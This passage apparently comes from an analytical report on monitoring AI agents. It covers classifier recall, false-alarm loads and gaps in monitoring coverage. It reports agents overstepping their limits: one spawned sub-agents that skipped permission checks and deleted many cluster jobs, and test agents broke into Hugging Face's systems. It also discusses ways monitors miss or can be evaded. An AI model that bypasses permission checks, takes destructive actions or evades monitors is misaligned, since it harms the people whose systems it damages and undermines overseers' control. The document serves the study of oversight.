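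Four incidents are also far too few to measure recall. If a monitor caught all four, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still extend down to 40%. Developers could pool their cases, but incidents at different companies would involve different models, tools and permissions.

Developers can produce thousands of staged cases, but these may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Auto mode's classifier caught 94% of the staged data thefts and 83% of the real overeager actions. Sending secret data to a stranger is wrong in nearly every session, whereas an overeager action often looks like reasonable problem-solving. If a company sets its threshold using only the staged thefts, it will probably overestimate how many real violations it catches. Using Apollo's attacks could lead it to underestimate that number, because Apollo designed them to find the classifier's weaknesses, and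 Anthropic considers them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when agents take many actions. Auto mode's classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so it would raise 40,000 false alarms over ten million harmless actions. An agent can respond to most of these by trying something else. If each one went to a person instead, a team that reads 50 a week would need about 15 years.

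### Incidents that came to light without an alarm

Some agents were not monitored at all. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the offline monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs.

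Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters when the report appeared.

The earliest of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in April 2026 and also went undetected for about three months, according to the company's own account, cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

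The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because its search had left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. thezvi cites Anthropic's failure to notice the earlier incidents as a reason to doubt that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. This is a strong objection to the coverage Anthropic had at the time, but weaker evidence about how well the monitors judge what they do read.

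Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. Anthropic also put a classifier into higher-risk training environments and adapted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Wider coverage will send more alarms to the second stage, which will have to filter more strictly to keep the reviewers' load at about 50 trajectories a week.

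In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, including its monitoring and the isolation of its systems. This response does not show why the agents got as far as they did. A company might expand its monitoring because no monitor had covered the agents, because a monitor had scored their actions below its alarm threshold, or because staff had not answered an alarm. An unanswered alarm would be a case of alarm fatigue only if earlier alarms that needed no action had made staff less responsive.
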